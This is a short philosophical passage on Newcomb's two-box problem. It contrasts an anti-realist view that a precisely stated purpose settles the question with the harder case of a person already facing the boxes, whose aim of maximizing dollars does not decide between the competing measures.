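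The anti-realist thinks that once someone states a purpose precisely enough, there is nothing left to debate. The engineer who has yet to write her robot's program has such a purpose, and so does the policy-maker whose score Sjölander defines. The purpose of a person already standing in front of the two boxes is harder to state. Wanting as much money as possible doesn't settle it, because every measure the two sides propose is in dollars.
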